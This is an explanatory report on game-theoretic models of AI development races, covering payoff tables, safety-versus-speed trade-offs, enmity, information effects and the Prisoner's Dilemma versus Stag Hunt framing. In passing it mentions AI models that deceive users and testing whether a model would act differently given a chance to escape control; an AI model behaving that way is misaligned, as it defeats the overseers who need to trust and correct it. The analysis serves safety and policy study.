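# Racing dynamics in AI development: how winner-take-all and everyone-loses payoffs affect safety

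## What AI developers are competing for and what they could all lose

In an AI race, companies or countries try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Racing dynamics are the pressures this competition puts on them. A developer that would spend six more months testing a system if it had no competition may decide it doesn't have time when a rival is close behind. Economists have studied similar pressures in patent races, and arms control scholars have studied them in the build-up of nuclear weapons.

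Many AI developers believe that most of the gain will go to whoever builds advanced AI first. Many of them also believe that a badly built system could kill or disempower everyone, including its builder. Here, "catastrophe" means a disaster caused by AI that every competitor suffers, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

### Who is competing

At the end of 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models that the public can use. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. China has many more developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens, including large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, estimates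 that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, on roughly a sixteenth of the computing power.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models keep changing. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter American chip controls and new defences against copying American models might widen the gap to nine months.

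The American government treats AI development as a contest between nations. Its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and on 29 September 2026 President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Several of the executives who visited the White House that day had asked for a slowdown, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). China seems no more willing to slow down, but it may have a different goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, found that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in particular uses of AI.

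### Why the first might stay first

In most industries a six-month lead wears away, but in AI it may grow, because AI can do AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the argument that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. The speed of progress would then depend on how good the best available systems are at that work, so the developer with the better system would also improve faster, and its lead would widen on its own.

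Fast progress alone does not increase a leader's relative advantage. If two developers both double their capability every six months and one is six months ahead, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. For the relative lead to grow, the doubling time has to shorten as the systems improve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that it does. Its economic model follows a developer from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the distance and about 3 on the second. When the leader finished, a rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway, and one six months behind would be less than a third of the way. These are scenario numbers fitted to a forecast, not measurements.

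Some who accept the argument expect the lead to turn into political power. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Amadori and colleagues list ways that proponents of the idea think a leader could gain this advantage, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate and missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear deterrence.

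There are good reasons to doubt that the winner would gain such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that it may require a very large lead, which is hard to build while governments can steal models more or less at will. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not impose the government it wanted. The commercial version of the claim has not held up well so far either. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In November 2026 Anthropic led the ranking that Tom's Hardware cited, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between it and the best Chinese model. These doubts concern the actual size of the prize, but how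 hard developers race depends on how large they believe it is.

### What safety costs

Safety investment is the time, compute and staff that a developer devotes to making its AI less likely to cause a disaster, along with the speed it gives up to do so. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying why they misbehave, releasing systems in stages and sometimes waiting. Nearly all of this uses time or resources that could have produced the next model sooner. For example, engineers who can find out why a model deceives its users could instead be training a better model.

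Gan divides a developer's compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them, among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In the full-speed case, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Giving safety research more means taking compute from customers, which reduces revenue, or from capability research, which slows development.

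In Gan's model, halving the share of compute for capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, delays arrival by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22. The delay is short because total compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it at each stage. Extra safety chips have diminishing returns. Quadrupling the safety share makes safety knowledge grow only one and a half times as fast. Even at the 5 percent share, a year of safety research cuts the monthly danger from every later system to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

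Time is therefore valuable, and a race makes it scarce. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on the game theory of such a slowdown, explains this as slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Amodei also said that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, a passage that Qian takes as a starting point in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. On that view, a longer lead allows a greater slowdown. With Gan's numbers, a company with a six-month lead could halve its research share and still finish ahead of a rival that followed the full-speed path, but a company with a three-month lead could not.

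### Payoffs for winning, losing and catastrophe

To reason about what competitors will do, game theorists give each player a payoff for each outcome, a number that is higher the better the outcome is for that player. The four payoff symbols used here follow *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026.

- W is your payoff if you win safely: your AI arrives first and stays under control.
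- L is your payoff if your rival wins safely.
- D is the payoff from catastrophe, the same for everyone.
- p is the probability that the winner's AI causes catastrophe.

If neither developer builds, both get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The payoff of an uncertain outcome is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers below (W = 10, D = −100) are illustrative, and only their ratio matters.

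The first case is a pure zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so L = −W. The probability p is zero because catastrophe cannot happen. Each cell lists your payoff, then your rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | L, W (−10, 10) |
| You build | W, L (10, −10) | 0, 0 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperating: any deal that gave one more would take it from the other. A treaty under which both hold back would replace an average payoff of 0 each with a guaranteed 0 each.

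The table also illustrates a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. We can find one by checking each cell for a player who could gain this way. If both hold back, either could get 10 instead of 0 by building, so this cell is not an equilibrium. If only one builds, the other could raise its payoff from −10 to 0 by building too, so those cells are not equilibria either. If both build, a player who switched to holding back would fall from 0 to −10, so this cell is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and in other games it can be bad for every player.

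President Trump expressed the zero-sum view on 29 September 2026, the day he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, according to the news agency IANS, adding that there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place.

In a winner-take-all contest, the first to arrive gets nearly all the gain and the rest get little, whereas in a zero-sum game the loser loses as much as the winner gains. Two companies after the same market are close to winner-take-all, with the loser's payoff, L, near zero. A government that expects its rival to subjugate it is in a zero-sum game. If L is 0, the winner's payoff, W, is 10, and there is no danger of catastrophe, two equally matched builders can expect 5 each, so both would rather race than have nobody build. In a zero-sum game they could expect only 0. A contest also stops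 being strictly zero-sum if competing has a cost. In the LessWrong essay's example of a nuclear arms race, building weapons costs 1 and a side that builds alone takes 2 from the other. When both build, each has spent 1 and gained nothing, so both would benefit from an agreement not to build.

The other extreme is a pure all-lose payoff, where p = 1 and any AI that anyone builds ends in a catastrophe equally bad for every competitor, whoever caused it.

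| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | D, D (−100, −100) |
| You build | D, D (−100, −100) | D, D (−100, −100) |

W and L drop out because neither player ever receives them. Building never benefits you, because it lowers your payoff by 100 if your rival holds back and makes no difference if your rival builds. Both holding back is a Nash equilibrium. Both building is also one, since a player who switches while the other builds gains nothing, but neither player has a reason to build. Mateusz quotes a critic of the American race with China who calls it a "suicide race" that both parties lose "if either one crosses the finish line".

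The best-known statement of the all-lose view is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but leaders from Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signers committed themselves to less than the table above. They accept that D is the same for all, since extinction is a loss for every competitor, but they spoke of a risk, which means a p between 0 and 1. All three went on building AI, which they would have had no reason to do if they were sure that p was 1.

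Most writers on the subject combine winner-take-all and everyone-loses payoffs. In Gan's model, developers compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each state three possible results: a safe win, a safe loss, and a catastrophe that is ruinous for all. It lets the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of a safe win. Here is the combination in this report's notation, with L = −10 and p = 5 percent.

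| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | (1 − p)L + pD, (1 − p)W + pD (−14.5, 4.5) |
| You build | (1 − p)W + pD, (1 − p)L + pD (4.5, −14.5) | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD each (−5, −5) |

A developer that builds alone has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs it 100, for an average of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. The rival that held back loses 10 or 100 with the same probabilities, for an average of −9.5 − 5 = −14.5. If both build, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, and the risk of catastrophe leaves each with an average of −5. Whatever the other does, each developer does better by building, yet both would get 0 if they held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a higher chance of catastrophe can turn it into a Stag Hunt, in which each would hold back if it could count on the other to do so.

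The payoff table a person has in mind depends mostly on p. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines. Believers in the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without leading to world domination or extinction, so for them W and D both shrink towards the stakes of ordinary business. People also disagree about L, since a rival's safe victory might be nearly as good as your own or nearly as bad as extinction. This scale is called enmity in some models.

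The value of p is fixed in all three tables, although developers partly determine it. Roussel and colleagues set it at zero for a state that pauses to make its AI as safe as possible and at 15 percent for one that races, a figure informed by surveys of AI researchers. In their model, pausing slows a state down and so reduces its chance of getting W.

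## How a prize for the winner lowers safety

The tables above hold the probability of catastrophe fixed, but in the best-known model of an AI race it depends on the developers' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents this model, in which each team chooses how safe to be, knowing that extra safety slows it down.

### How the model works

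There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk, because nobody runs their AI.

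Safety ranges from 0 to 1, so μ measures how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a weak team that drops every precaution will usually still lose to a strong one. If μ is 0.1, ability hardly matters and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a catastrophe, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory.

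In terms of the payoffs W, L and D, enmity is (W − L)/(W − D). The combined table above had W = 10, L = −10 and D = −100, which gives 20/110, or about 0.18. So you can lose as much as your rival gains and still have low enmity, as long as a catastrophe would be far worse than losing. Enmity between companies may be low too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that a firm might prefer a competitor's success to a disaster because being first brings only a modest advantage, or because the disaster would damage the economy the firm depends on.

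### Why every team cuts corners

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth about AI research in 2013, because groups knew their staff and money but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. The teams all face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

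To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others stay where they are.

- The gain: the team now overtakes its best rival whenever that rival was ahead by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ. The AI succeeds with probability s whichever team builds it, but the team gets 1 from its own success and 1 − e from a rival's. Winning is therefore worth an extra se, and the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
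- The loss: with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a catastrophe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

If the gain is larger, every team keeps cutting. The cutting stops when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. Both teams have cut safety by the same amount, so each still wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen full safety. But each has an expected payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

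With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe rises to 80 percent. Adding teams doesn't change a team's gain from cutting a little safety, but it reduces the expected loss. A team's own precautions matter to it only when it wins, and with five teams it expects to win one time in five. Since every team makes the same calculation, the winner will have cut its safety too.

### When teams know how capable they are

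If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability c chooses safety c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. With two teams and e = 1 this is c/2, so a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1 and a team with capability 1 chooses 0.5. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they rarely win and so have little to lose by being careless.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader and the second-placed team matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, so the follower gets nothing if the leader wins. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, which gives the follower about a 30 percent chance of success instead of nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the follower could overtake only by dropping its own safety to zero. In general, for a lead of Δ, enmity of e and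 a leader's safety of s, the follower gets about s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by staying behind. The leader chooses the safety that makes these equal, s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Averaging over the teams' possible capabilities gives the overall probability of catastrophe. In the private case it is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ ≤ en − e + 1. In the public case it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ ≤ e, and for larger μ it has the additional term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). The table gives the results for μ = 1.

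| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. With two teams and e = 1, learning its own capability makes no team safer. The strongest possible team still chooses a safety level of 0.5, as it would have without knowing, and every other team chooses less. The weakest teams drop their precautions because they have almost nothing to lose. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay ahead, which puts the same pressure on the teams above them. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to give up almost all its safety to keep its lead.

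Whether public or private information is safer depends on enmity and on μ. At low enmity, public information is much safer. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of only 0.1, the formulas give a 10 percent probability of catastrophe when information is public and 39 percent when it is private. With public information, a weak team can see that it is far behind and gives up, since it doesn't much mind the other team winning. With private information, it still cuts corners in the hope that its rival is weak too.

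When ability matters a lot, keeping teams' capabilities private is safer than making them public. A team that knows only its own capability takes serious risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner requires all n teams to be weak. The probability of that falls like 1/μⁿ as μ, the importance of ability, grows. When capabilities are public, the danger is a close race, which requires only that the top two teams be near each other, and its probability falls like 1/μ. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more when enmity is low and ability matters little, and otherwise should keep their capabilities secret, though they add that secrecy can damage the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

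### When more teams make the race safer

Unless safety is already complete, adding teams always increases the danger when teams know no one's capability, including their own, or know everyone's. With private information and a large μ, extra teams can reduce the danger. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of catastrophe from 3.0 to 1.3 percent under private information but raises it from 10 to 22 percent under public information. With private information, only weak teams are careless, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With public information, a larger field makes it more likely that the top two teams are close in capability.

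This exception isn't much use as a policy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that splitting up an existing team to take advantage of it would require making the new teams forget one another's capabilities. They recommend encouraging teams to merge.

Gan gets a similar result from a different model, in which labs choose how fast to do research. A lab will accept another month of delay only if it removes enough danger, and the amount required rises with the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down somewhat as others join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates. With three labs, a common limit on research would lengthen the race from 18 months at full speed to 69 months.

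Gan also estimates that the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit if development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger that its speed adds for the others. These shares depend heavily on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan set so that the labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. They show how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain racing at that speed.

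Openness in Gan's model also has the opposite effect from openness in Armstrong's. Gan's labs share their findings, so if every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. Armstrong's teams instead learn how strong their rivals are, which can tempt them to overtake. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave things out, so they would slow the labs by less.

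### How luck changes the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Real research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins about 62 percent of the time when m = 1 and about 95 percent when m = 6. Armstrong's model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

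The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are equal in capability. In Armstrong's model, they would drop all their precautions. In the version with luck, each state's best choice is a safety level of 2/(me), or full safety if this is more than 1. At e = 1, both states take every precaution when m is 2 or less, but choose a safety level of one third at m = 6 and one tenth at m = 20. When luck decides most of the outcome, giving up safety raises a state's chance of winning too little to be worth it.

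Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is never safer for states to know only their own capabilities than to know nothing. Whether it is safer for them to know each other's as well depends on decisiveness, m. If m is low, public information is safer than private, because states that learn they are far apart stop competing and states that learn they are close can't gain much by cutting corners. If m is high, public information can be more dangerous. In the example they plot, with capabilities up to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it becomes more dangerous than private information at m = 6. The difference can't stay large as m keeps rising, since Armstrong's formulas give about 49 percent for both cases in the limit.

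They illustrate the two cases with Cold War races. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet Union hoped that the United States would give up, but it never showed that the missiles existed. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Also in 1957, the launch of the satellite Sputnik proved to everyone that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, then made it a priority.

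These examples fit the idea that beliefs about a rival affect how hard a country races, but they are weak evidence about safety. The missile race increased the number of missiles, and nobody measured how many precautions either side gave up. The atomic bomb is a closer case, because some of its American developers worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained uneasy, and the government went ahead partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

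### Leaders, followers and safer technology

In their draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader depends on enmity and on how capable the follower is, whereas Armstrong's public case implies that a close race is always more dangerous. Their model has two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. A state below level 3 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

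If enmity is moderate, or if the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower waits. The race then becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up, as in Armstrong's model. If enmity is high and the follower has a real chance, it gambles on deploying early, which may push the leader to take risks too. In that case the danger falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners far behind accept that they will lose, and runners who are level don't want to risk being caught cheating, but a runner slightly too far back can win only by taking a short cut.

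In the current contest between the United States and China, Armstrong's model suggests that a larger American lead would make both sides safer. But in the model of Stafford and colleagues, a larger lead could make a hostile and capable follower more reckless, at least until it was too far behind to have any chance.

They also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because states may respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In one example, the leader is at level 2, the follower is at level 1, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each time a state deploys it. If the more powerful version's risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the follower may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may hold back too. So if researchers cut the risk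 from 21 percent to 16 percent, both states would go from caution to always deploying the more powerful version, and the total probability of catastrophe could rise.

Risk compensation stops once both states are deploying the most powerful version, because they cannot become more reckless. Any additional safety then reduces the danger. Highly hostile states reach this point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help in a bitter race than in a mild one. The thresholds depend on assumed numbers, and Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous equilibrium wherever there are several, so the danger between real rivals could be greater.

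### Firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level. Resources put into speed raise a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while resources put into safety lower the chance of doom but delay AGI.

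If the industry has a fixed amount of resources, dividing them among more firms shifts a larger share to speed and raises the chance that AGI, when it arrives, ends in doom. This matches Armstrong's result for the case without information, where a team that is less likely to win has less reason to prioritize safety.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI on average. Below that number, each firm can expect to gain. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not the firm raced, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

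Armstrong's formula for teams that know nothing gives the same pattern. If W = 10, L = 0, D = −100 and μ = 0.5, then enmity is 10/110, or 1/11, and safety is 5.5/n, up to a maximum of 1.

| | Safety | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms | 1 | 0% | 2 |
| Six firms | 0.917 | 8.3% | −6.8 |

With five firms, each has a one-in-five chance of winning 10. Adding a sixth makes all of them slightly less careful. Because each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, ten times the prize, its expected payoff from racing is now −6.8. Yet no firm does better by leaving. If one dropped out and the other five didn't change their safety, it would still face an 8.3 percent chance of losing 100 and would have no chance of the prize, for an expected payoff of −8.3.

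But if the sixth firm could leave publicly before the others chose, the remaining five would go back to full safety and expect 2 each, and the firm that left would get 0. This is why credible commitments matter in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A firm that convinces its rivals it will go slowly and spend more on safety gives them a reason to slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. However, a firm would do better still by promising restraint and then secretly speeding up, so a promise that nobody can check won't change what the others do.

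The other policies they examine also work by changing what each firm wants to do:

- Consolidation can reduce the danger by bringing the number of firms down.
- Limits on resources such as computing power can help or hurt. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can let each spend more on safety, so a limit could make things worse. Dziuda suggests combining a cap on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.
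- A government project that puts safety ahead of speed can make private competitors more cautious, even though it adds another participant to the race.

Bueno de Mesquita also suggests why companies that race hard might still ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone lets a firm take more care without falling behind, so a firm could support it without any special concern for the public. That would help explain why some executives warn about AI and keep building it, though they might also be sincerely worried or want to burden smaller competitors.

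Nobody knows whether today's leading companies are above or below the critical number, because that depends on the size of the prize and the danger, and nobody has measured either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another economic model, also finds conditions under which rivals deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. It calls these conditions the "suicide region".

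### Where the assumptions matter

Armstrong's model assumes that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a catastrophe. This assumption makes the percentages in its results look alarming, but it also makes the teams more careful than they might otherwise be. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe were 15 percent, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use for a state that races. A team that cut its safety would then add much less danger for the same gain in speed. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of only 0.18, the gain from cutting is always at least twice the loss, so both teams drop every precaution and the overall risk is 15 percent. In the original model, the same two teams create no risk. Developers who think the worst case is unlikely could therefore create more danger than developers who are sure that carelessness would kill them.

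The teams also choose their level of safety once and never reconsider. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams reaching equilibrium by gradually trimming their precautions in response to one another, but in the model itself a team can't watch a rival slow down and do the same. Other models allow this, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can change speed at any moment. A developer may also become more careful as it gets closer to building powerful AI, if its leaders come to believe the system could kill people. This weakens the argument that teams are better off not knowing their own capabilities, because a team that doesn't know how close it is also doesn't know when extra precautions would matter most.

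Another simplification is that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. In practice, a company that is behind still trains and tests powerful systems, and one of those could go wrong first. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions also count, up to half of the total. If neither state knows either one's capability, enmity is 1, μ = 1 and the higher score always wins, giving the loser's precautions half of the total weight lowers each state's safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 50 to 75 percent. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but now controls only half of the result, so it leaves more of the precautions to its rival.

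Companies are most likely to dispute the assumption that safety only slows a team down. Much of what developers call safety work also improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't delete their files, and the methods that produce this behavior can also make the model less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues accept a version of this point for weapons. They say the design that gives the greatest advantage may also reduce some of the shared risks, but that there is usually still a trade-off on other risks.

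The model can account for this objection. Suppose the first 0.4 of safety improves the product without slowing development. Every team would then choose at least 0.4, however strong the competition. With five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 80 to 60 percent. Competition would still remove all safety beyond 0.4.

The commercial return on safety work depends on whether customers can see the results. They will notice if a model makes mistakes every day, but not whether a company spent six months checking if its model would behave differently given the chance to escape control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, offers social media as a warning. Companies competed to give users what they would click on, and competition didn't stop recommendation algorithms from spreading addictive content.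 The comparison is imperfect, since an AI company would suffer in a catastrophe, while a social media company doesn't usually suffer from the harm it does to its users. But the teams in Armstrong's model cut corners even though they share the danger.

The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, which isn't true of real competitors. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where e is the follower's enmity, because the leader has to stop the follower from overtaking. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a follower with an enmity of 1 can't choose a safety above 0.2 without letting the follower overtake. Even a leader that doesn't care who wins would want to prevent that, because the follower would have to be even less careful to get past. If the follower's enmity were 0.25, the leader could choose 0.8. A leader that wants to build safely therefore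 has a reason to make losing less painful for its rivals, for example through a windfall clause, a promise to share extremely large profits from AI. But the follower would have to believe the promise, and the leader would be making it before it had any profits to share.

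## When a catastrophe would hit every competitor

The models in the previous section predict how careful developers will be once they are racing. Developers must first choose whether to build the dangerous system at all. People who think that stopping would put any developer at too great a disadvantage often describe this choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Others think the prospect of a shared catastrophe makes it a Stag Hunt.

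### How the two games differ

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

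Two AI developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each of them ranks the four possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. You build and your rival holds back.
2. Both of you hold back.
3. Both of you build.
4. You hold back and your rival builds.

Each developer does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both developers therefore build, though both would prefer that neither did.

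In a Stag Hunt, the top two outcomes change places, so each developer does best when both hold back. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter will go after whichever animal they expect the other to go after. Both developers holding back and both building are therefore Nash equilibria.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a treaty works only if it punishes cheating, because each side gains by cheating even if it is certain that the other will comply. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to comply as long as the other does, so the treaty mainly needs to let each side check that the other is complying.

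### The case that racing always pays

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable in a tight race to superintelligence because "breakout" would be too easy. A country that fell months behind might never catch up, so each country would be tempted to dash ahead and would fear that its rival was about to do the same.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length a 2026 post by Hunter Ash that compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation stops its enemies from using theirs. Ash argues that AGI allows no such standoff because building it and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate by building its own once a rival had succeeded. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north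 of 50%".

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this kind of reasoning for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, less than a half, of arriving first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

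Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and otherwise a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The table gives one country's payoffs for two values of c.

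| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| You accelerate alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| You keep the baseline pace alone | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, each country does best by accelerating alone, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When c is 3, each does best if both keep the baseline pace. The RAND report concludes that the game depends on how the danger compares with the advantage of arriving first, so the race need not be a Prisoner's Dilemma, despite the report's title.

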